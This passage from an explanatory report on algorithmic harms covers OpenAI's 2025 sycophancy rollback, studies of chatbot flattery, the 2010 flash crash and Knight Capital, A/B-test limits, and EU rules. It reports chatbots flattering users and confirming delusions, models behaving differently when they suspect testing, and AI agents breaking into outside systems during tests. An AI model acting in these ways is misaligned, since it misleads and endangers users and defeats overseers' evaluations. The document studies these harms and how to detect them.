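The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' unease. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, considered this the biggest mistake of the episode. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight. Testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and OpenAI did not report in its post how often those feelings turn out to matter.

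### A quick correction

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored its use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

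OpenAI took five days to correct the fault, while Facebook took more than a year to start reducing its boost for long chains of reshares, and the Dutch tax office kept demanding full repayment for a decade after its lawyers' warning. The fault in ChatGPT was easy to notice because anyone who had used it the week before could compare the two versions, and users complained. OpenAI also still had the old model and could restore it.

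OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI addressed a related problem that October by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

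A fainter fault might not have been corrected so quickly. Had the update made ChatGPT only a little more flattering, the tests would have looked just as good and fewer users would have complained. The restored model also had faults. Clinicians compared GPT-4o with the October 2025 GPT-5 model on difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the newer model. These figures cover more than sycophancy, but they show how much room for improvement remained after the rollback. Someone who tests a model for only an afternoon may also miss signs of risk, which OpenAI later acknowledged can be subtle and spread across many messages.

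### Does flattery change people's judgment?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time.

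In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers made one version about as sycophantic as commercial models and the other less so. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the more sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how many people later apologized.

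Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 Americans a range of decisions, such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger or invest in stocks. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked to a chatbot that behaved like ordinary commercial ones, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

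The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. But people who used it moved away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. They also did slightly better on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The extra-sycophantic version removed most of the benefit but did not measurably push people apart.

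Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one and still better than none, because even a biased list of arguments may include some the person had not considered. The subject probably matters too, since few people have as much pride invested in how they split three dollars as in a quarrel with a sister.

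Both experiments involved short conversations, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot over several weeks. The conversations made them feel good at the time but did not make them more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives. Talking to other people came to feel more effortful. If this is common, people could hear less often that they are wrong, because friends and relatives are often the ones who tell them.

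*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that in another trial, Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignment had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

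Experiments can show how flattery affects volunteers, but not how often it causes serious problems in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that might lead people to believe false things, hand their moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions for them.

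To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe".

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
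|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted on the chatbot's guidance and regretted it | 0.018% |

The last two rates amount to about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. In some, users sent messages the chatbot had written to partners or relatives and wished they hadn't. In others, they ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The chatbot most often encouraged false beliefs by agreeing with what the user already suspected. In most such conversations, feedback within the conversation made the problem worse, as the user built on each confirmation.

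The risk was highest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of actual harm as lower bounds, because people who regret following the advice may never return to say so. But the model that rated the conversations could also have flagged harm where there was none, and no one could ask the users what they had done. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings had changed. Conversations with these problems also received a thumbs-up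 more often than average, so another company's users, like OpenAI's, sometimes approve of answers that may be bad for them.

The researchers suggest that such incidents could compound, because a person who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances that reflect it. Someone who leaves a partner over a false belief, for instance, loses a person who might have corrected the next one. The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not track whether this happened to anyone. Its findings also fall far short of the permanent loss of human influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, although Raymond Douglas worked on both papers.

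### Signs of crisis and evidence of harm

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer converted these into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
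| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures are uncertain, and some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI points out that tests for rare conditions can produce many false positives. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, it will flag about ten healthy people for every sick one.

Even accurate figures would not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will tell a chatbot. The table would count such a conversation the same way whether ChatGPT's answer led the person to call a helpline or made things worse. To measure harm, researchers would need to know what happened to these people afterwards, and how similar people fared with a different chatbot or none.

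OpenAI's tests of its models' answers are more useful for judging the company's conduct. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the October 2025 model behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, up from 27% for the version of GPT-5 released in August. This shows that better training can change how a model responds to people in crisis, and that the August model often fell short. The tests did not measure how many people either model helped or hurt.

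### The lawsuits

Families who believe ChatGPT contributed to a death have sued OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against the company, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules for defective products.

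The lawsuits cover much more than the April update. In City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication in January 2026, nine months after the rollback. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT that February, but the complaints also cover a later death, that of the Lebanese family's 15-year-old son in April 2026.

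OpenAI disputes that it caused the deaths. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company blamed the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, on his misuse of ChatGPT. The rulings so far have mostly concerned procedure. For example, Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself to continue alongside a related state case, without deciding whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

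Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement. OpenAI describes the flattery in the April update as accidental, but the states may obtain internal documents that support or contradict that account.

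Another 41 suits, over a school shooting in Canada, are mainly about whether OpenAI should have warned the police about the killer's account, rather than about flattery. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a judge in November to dismiss them. A hearing on OpenAI's earlier request to move the case to Canada is due on 17 December.

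### How sycophantic are current models?

Chatbots still tend to agree with their users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. Newer models were not clearly more or less sycophantic than older ones, though the paper dates from May 2026 and does not cover later models. Yang and colleagues tested three small models, and when a user disputed a correct answer about mathematics or medicine, the finished models switched to a wrong one in 43% to 68% of cases.

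These results are compatible with OpenAI's progress on conversations about delusions and suicide. A model trained not to confirm that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts can still take the user's side in a quarrel about money. Taking the user's side is a much milder fault, but it affects many more conversations, and safety tests are less likely to detect it.

Whether chatbots become more flattering depends partly on what users reward. The flattering systems in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* win because customers prefer them, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred a chatbot with a commercial level of sycophancy to a franker one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like about as much flattery as they already get. If so, training on their approval would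 keep chatbots sycophantic without making them steadily more so. However, a short test may measure how much people enjoy flattery before they tire of it. Users who tried the April update before release seemed to like it, but others were complaining within days.

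## Automated trading: the crash of May 2010 and Knight Capital's losses in 2012

The cases so far have barely involved cascades, although Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario relies on one in which blackouts bring down financial markets. Markets are a good place to look for cascades, because trading programs react to one another's prices within a fraction of a second. On 6 May 2010 automated selling briefly wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program cost the broker Knight Capital over $460 million. Most of these programs followed fixed rules that people had written, so these events are better evidence about speed and connection than about machine learning.

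### How one sale became a crash

In September 2010, the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and shares, published a joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main findings.

Prices had been falling all day amid bad news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the sale was meant to protect the company against a fall in the shares it owned. The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

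The program in effect used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, it might sell 1,800 in the next. If other programs then passed the same contracts back and forth and volume rose to 60,000, it would sell 5,400, even though no new investor wanted to buy.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, absorbed some of the early selling and then began to sell too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the joint report's finding that in 14 seconds, at the worst point of the crash, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

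Other traders spread the fall to the stock market. When E-minis became cheaper than the shares they track, these traders bought E-minis and sold either the shares or SPY, a fund that follows the same index. The Dow Jones index, already down 3.9%, lost another 573 points in five minutes. According to SEC testimony, that left it 9.16% below the previous day's close, not quite far enough to halt trading across the whole stock market.

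By 2:45:28 buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 E-minis, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, then stopped trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still place or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

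Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes. Some investors had left instructions to sell automatically if a price dropped below a certain level, and there were now hardly any buyers for these orders. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. At one point Apple traded at almost $100,000 a share. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08 p.m. Over 20,000 trades had taken place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, and after the close the exchanges cancelled them as clearly erroneous. Trades with smaller price differences stood, so anyone who had sold at half the proper price had to accept the loss.

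### Disputes about the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. Together, these traders and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The crash therefore did not require the high-frequency traders' programs to malfunction. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The joint report relied partly on a preliminary version of this research, so the report and the paper are not fully independent.

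Some researchers and companies have challenged the regulators' focus on the large sale. CME Group (2010) replied that the sale was a series of genuine hedging transactions and that CME's own markets had worked properly, though CME had an interest in saying so. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller had only placed orders that waited for a buyer. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later found that about half of the seller's orders were of that kind and the rest were orders to sell at once.

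Menkveld and Yueshen also found that the links between markets had begun to fail before prices collapsed. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that when traders stop buying in one market and selling in another, a seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. On this account, the links that spread the selling to shares had also been bringing buyers to the futures market, so cutting them could make a crash worse. The large seller itself lost an estimated $99 million to $230 million by selling at poor prices.

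In 2015 US authorities blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had practised "spoofing", placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them, to give a false impression of supply. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market that day, and he admitted contributing to the imbalance. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had helped the government identify other cheats.

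Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They found that orders placed as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices, and that the large sale in an already volatile market was enough to explain the crash. According to the CFTC's own timeline, he cancelled the main group of orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall. But Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that other programs had reacted to his orders, because nobody outside the firms knows what those programs were responding to.

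Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of some SPY trades arrived up to 90 seconds late, so traders may have been seeing old prices without knowing it. Shortly after the pause, the system began marking these reports as late, and the recovery followed. They call this finding preliminary and accept that the pause may still have been necessary.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

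Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong at the firm. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

One of Knight's programs, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares already bought or sold, and did not test whether the old code still worked afterward. In July 2012 staff installed new code that was turned on by the same switch as the old code. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

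On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server received orders with the switch on and ran the old code. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the server bought 500 and then kept buying, because it no longer tracked how many it had bought. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

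Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the problem between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails named the program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled" (Power Peg was the old code). But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

Senior staff noticed unusually large holdings building up when trading began. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions eventually exceeded 3,000 times that limit. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so they began running the old code too.

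The previous October, Knight had traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. That smaller accident could have prompted a wider review, but Knight fixed only that problem and did not ask whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, which helped some other traders and hurt others. But this was hardly a cascade, because the SEC's order describes no other firm that failed as a result, and almost all the damage it records fell on Knight.

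### What stopped the damage from spreading

Both failures produced prices that people could recognize as wrong. Nothing had happened to Accenture's business that could make its shares worth one cent. Anyone who bought them near that price could make a large profit, so traders had a reason to correct the error without waiting for a regulator. The pause gave traders a few seconds to do so, and the cancellations removed the most extreme trades.

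Capital requirements helped contain the loss at Knight. Regulators make brokers keep a reserve of their own money so that they can still pay customers and trading partners after a loss. A firm with a $500 million reserve can absorb a $460 million loss. If it had only $100 million, others would bear the remaining $360 million and might then be unable to pay their own debts. Knight still had serious difficulty meeting its capital requirements after the loss, and it merged with another trading company, GETCO, 11 months later.

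After the 2010 crash, US regulators and exchanges added several safeguards. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has halted all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day. This rule would have stopped trading in the 2010 crash, when the index was down 8.58% at the worst point (SEC and CFTC, 2010). Accenture could no longer fall to one cent in three minutes, because individual shares can now trade only within a band around their recent average price. Trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band.

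In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to block wrong or excessive orders before they reach the market. Most of the rule was in force well before Knight's accident. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but it had not considered whether the program that later failed might malfunction. In 2013 Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

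Brief crashes have continued. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and share prices plunged until people realized the report was false. The pound had a flash crash in October 2016. Trading halts limit how far prices fall in such crashes, but they do not remove the causes.

### Trading systems that learn

Central banks now worry that systems that learn could react to one another less predictably. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress, though it also said AI could make markets more efficient. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, was concerned about financial companies relying on a few outside AI suppliers, according to Regulation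 Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025).

By April 2026, according to the Bank of England, firms were already using AI in trading, and the Bank was running simulations of its effects. It rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the simulations would focus on "herding", where many AI agents sell at once and deepen a market fall. In June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said the risk might require new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

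Andrew Bailey, who heads the Bank of England and chairs the FSB, is in less of a hurry to regulate. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* quotes his view that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" should come first. The Bank has also warned about the high share prices of AI companies, which are a separate danger because human investors can create a bubble without AI traders. When those shares fell sharply in July, the Bank found no spillover to core markets.

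Most of these warnings concern what could happen, but a 2026 European Central Bank paper by Kartik Anand, Sophia Kazinnik and two colleagues, described in Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, provides some measured evidence. The researchers simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund, where it can make sense to leave early if you expect others to leave. Simple agents that learned only by trial and error tended to act together, and sometimes all withdrew when the fund's condition did not justify it. Agents based on large language models avoided these unjustified runs, but their predictions of what the others would do differed, so some withdrew and some stayed.

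This result gives some reason to doubt that language models will herd. They often make the same mistakes on test questions, but they may not make the same trades when each has to guess what the others will do. Their disagreement could prevent a rush to withdraw, but it could also make withdrawals harder to predict. A simulated fund is much simpler than a market with many kinds of traders, trading halts and regulators.

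### Protections that other systems lack

Feeds, risk scores and chatbots produce no sign of error as clear as a share price of one cent. The false benefit debts in the Netherlands and Australia took years to correct, even though people could check them. Nobody makes an instant profit by correcting a false debt or a patient's risk score, as a trader can by buying an underpriced share.

An automatic halt is also hard to build without an agreed sign of failure. OpenAI could quickly restore an older version of ChatGPT, but first its staff had to decide that the new one was too flattering. A company could set a limit in advance, such as a maximum number of wrong sepsis alerts, and stop using a model that exceeded it. Amsterdam did something similar with its welfare pilot. Such a limit is of little use if, like Knight's $2 million limit, it is not connected to anything that stops the system.

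Reversing the damage is harder still. An exchange can cancel a bad trade the same afternoon, but OpenAI's rollback could not undo a resignation or a quarrel that the flattering version had encouraged. Companies that run feeds and chatbots may have to pay damages, as Meta has, but usually only after long litigation. Knight, by contrast, lost its own money within the hour, which gave it a strong reason to find the fault that morning.

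## Whether companies can detect such mismatches

Unlike Knight, a company that runs a feed, a risk score or a chatbot usually has to search for the harm its system does. The table compares nine systems from the seven cases. It omits COMPAS because the vendor and its critics still disagree about whether it had a fault.

| System | Who first found the problem | Time since launch | What the operator already had | What brought a change |
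|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's feed | Outside researchers | About 7 years | Knowledge that angry replies brought more of the same, though since when is unclear | The company's own decision in 2026 |
| Facebook's 2018 formula | Its own staff | Months | User surveys and staff research | Staff proposals, some of which it adopted |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Government lawyers | 4 years | The lawyers' advice | Press coverage and a court ruling |
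| Robodebt | The department's lawyers | Before launch | The lawyers' advice | A court case |
| Hospital cost software | Outside researchers | Unknown | The data needed to find the bias | Contact from the researchers |
| Epic's sepsis model | Hospital researchers | 3 years | A more favourable test of its own | A new version, after the study |
| pymetrics | Outside researchers | At least 7 years | Complete records, and audits it had passed | No documented change |
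| GPT-4o update | Users and OpenAI's staff | 3 days | Some testers' unease | Complaints and the company's monitoring |
| Knight's trading program | Its own staff | Minutes | 97 unread emails | Its own losses |

In at least five of the nine cases, the organization had some evidence of the problem before anyone outside did. This probably overstates how much operators usually know, because much of the record comes from leaks, lawsuits and public inquiries. These tend to uncover documents containing warnings, which a company that never looked for problems would not have.

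The two mismatches found most quickly followed sudden changes, but patients and doctors using the hospital cost software had no earlier, fairer version to compare it with.

### Why the problems lasted

Sometimes nobody was measuring the harm. The maker of the hospital cost software checked its predictions against cost, not illness. No employer that used pymetrics could see how many of the people it rejected had also been rejected everywhere else.

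In other cases, someone ran a test that could not reveal the problem. Epic tested its sepsis model against billing codes that partly recorded what doctors had already noticed. OpenAI used users' approval both to train a model and to test it. The bias audit of pymetrics combined the results for all jobs. These checks may be worse than none, because a good result gives managers a reason to ignore doubts.

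In other cases, organizations did not act on warnings from their own experts. Facebook's executives, the Dutch tax office and the Australian welfare department all received such warnings. Better monitoring would have done little to fix Robodebt, the Australian programme, because nobody had both the authority to stop it and a reason to do so.

### How many users a test needs

Even a company that wants to find a rare harm faces a statistical limit. Suppose a serious harm, such as a psychotic episode, affects 10 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot each month, and a new version raises the figure to 15. The company runs an A/B test for a month. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally safe (a 5% significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). For rare harms, the number of users needed in each group is approximately:

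n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.00010 and 0.00015, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The formula gives about 784,000 users in each group, with about 78 cases expected in one group and 118 in the other. Chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 14 cases, so a gap of 40 stands out. With 10,000 users in each group, the company would expect one case in one group and one or two in the other, too few to tell the two rates apart.

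If the company released the new version to 1.2 billion users without noticing the rise, it would harm 60,000 more people a month.

A service of that size could easily run the test, since the two groups together make up about 0.13% of its users. The bigger difficulty is the assumption that the company records every case. People who become ill often stop using the product and rarely tell the company.

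| What the test has to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000, with every case recorded | 784,000 |
| The same rise, with one case in five recorded | 3.9 million |
| A rise from 10 to 11 per 100,000, with every case recorded | 16.5 million |

The rise in the last row would still harm 12,000 more people a month. Such rises are harder to detect when a company watches for many harms at once. If it tests for 20 separate harms at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm on average in each round of tests even if nothing has changed, and a stricter threshold requires still more users.

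Engagement is much easier to measure, because every user contributes to the average. A company needs about 157,000 users in each group to detect a change in time spent of a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is a fifth of the number it would need to detect a 50% rise in a serious harm. A company that trusts its tests equally in both cases will tend to adopt changes that increase use and miss some of the damage they do, even if nobody intends this.

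### What an A/B test leaves out

Some effects would escape an ordinary A/B test however many users it had.

A two-week test can't show what happens after a year. The music service Pandora gave nearly 35 million listeners different amounts of advertising and kept them in the same groups for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) found that advertising reduced listening three times as much as a one-month test would have suggested. Loneliness or a habit of relying on a chatbot's judgment might take as long to develop.

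*Effects on people who are not users.* When a chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, he may give the answer a thumbs-up, but the test doesn't measure the effect on his sister. Similarly, the navigation apps' data didn't record the residents of Leonia as dissatisfied customers. The customer for risk scores or hiring software is a hospital or an employer, so vendors almost never measure the satisfaction of the people harmed by errors.

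The experiments on X could not measure how a ranking changes what people post, and a company's own A/B tests have the same limitation, because the changed posts reach both the test group and the control group. Suppose a new ranking makes its users one point angrier, and also leads politicians to write posts that make everyone three points angrier. The test will show a difference of one point, although the full effect is four. A company could instead give the new ranking to some towns or countries and not to others. But people in one town influence one another, so a test in 50 towns is closer to having 50 participants than to having millions, and it can't detect a rare harm.

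### What companies can do

A *long-running holdout group* is a random set of users who keep the old version for months or years after everyone else has switched. The Pandora experiment used the same principle and is good evidence that the method reveals slow effects on use. The method can reveal slow effects on well-being only if the company also asks about it. A holdout group can't show effects that reach everyone, including the holdout users, and keeping an old AI model running for a small group costs money.

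User surveys helped Facebook and YouTube see problems that engagement measures did not show. Surveys work best for things people can judge, such as whether they enjoyed a video. They are weaker when people can't see the cause of a problem, or when the system has changed what they want.

Automated analysis of conversations can find rare problems that would take enormous A/B tests to detect. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140. Comparing two samples of that size, taken a few months apart, would have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% relative rise in that rate. The comparison would hold even if the model reading the conversations made many mistakes, as long as it made them at the same rate both times. But this method can't establish what happened to people after the risky conversations it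 finds.

Such monitoring matters more as tests before release become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models are distinguishing tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic said in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. None of the nine systems in the table failed for this reason, but a model that behaved better when it suspected a test could pass even a well-designed test for flattery.

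*Incident reporting* depends on people being able to report a problem and on somebody reading the reports. Knight's emails went unread. Facebook and Instagram made reporting unnecessarily hard. Users in the EU had needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content, and Meta has promised to reduce this to two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. That change concerns illegal posts more than the ranking, but a company that discourages complaints also loses information about its own product. Reports can't reveal a harm that victims don't know about, such as a risk score that is slightly too low.

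*Outside audits* have the strongest record in the table. Outsiders found the problems with the cost software, the sepsis model and pymetrics, and in each case they had detailed records that let them compare the system's output with something its maker had not checked. Auditors also need to be free to choose what to investigate, since audits that follow a fixed formula do worse, as New York's did with pymetrics.

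### What European law requires

The EU has gone furthest in making some of these checks compulsory, mainly through two laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed part of one of them.

| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the risks a service poses to society, and undergo audits | Very large platforms and search engines | In force |
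| Give researchers access to public data | The same | In force since 2023 |
| Give approved researchers access to non-public data | The same | In force since October 2025 |
| Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the rules for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, credit and justice | Makers and users of these systems | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
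| Meet the rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | The same | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The first three duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the others from the AI Act.

Makers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale according to a written plan. The postponement covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so in practice this duty is delayed too. The Commission, the EU's executive, has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plans.

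Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a further gap. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they will cover it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore sell a hiring model in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules by leaving its design unchanged. Such a model can still become less accurate, for instance because different people start applying for the job.

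The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, were not postponed. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office now supervises AI built into very large platforms and can carry out inspections. Under the new law, the office will start from the platforms' own risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, so the quality of those assessments matters for both laws.

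The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers. In October it asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information after their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The break-ins were conspicuous, and both companies disclosed them. A chatbot becoming slightly more flattering would probably not count as a serious incident, so its maker would not have to report it.

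### How the Digital Services Act has worked so far

In another case under the DSA, the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not properly examined whether its own recommender spread illegal products. The Commission had testers buy goods on the site anonymously, a check Temu could have run itself, and a very high percentage of the chargers they bought failed basic safety tests.

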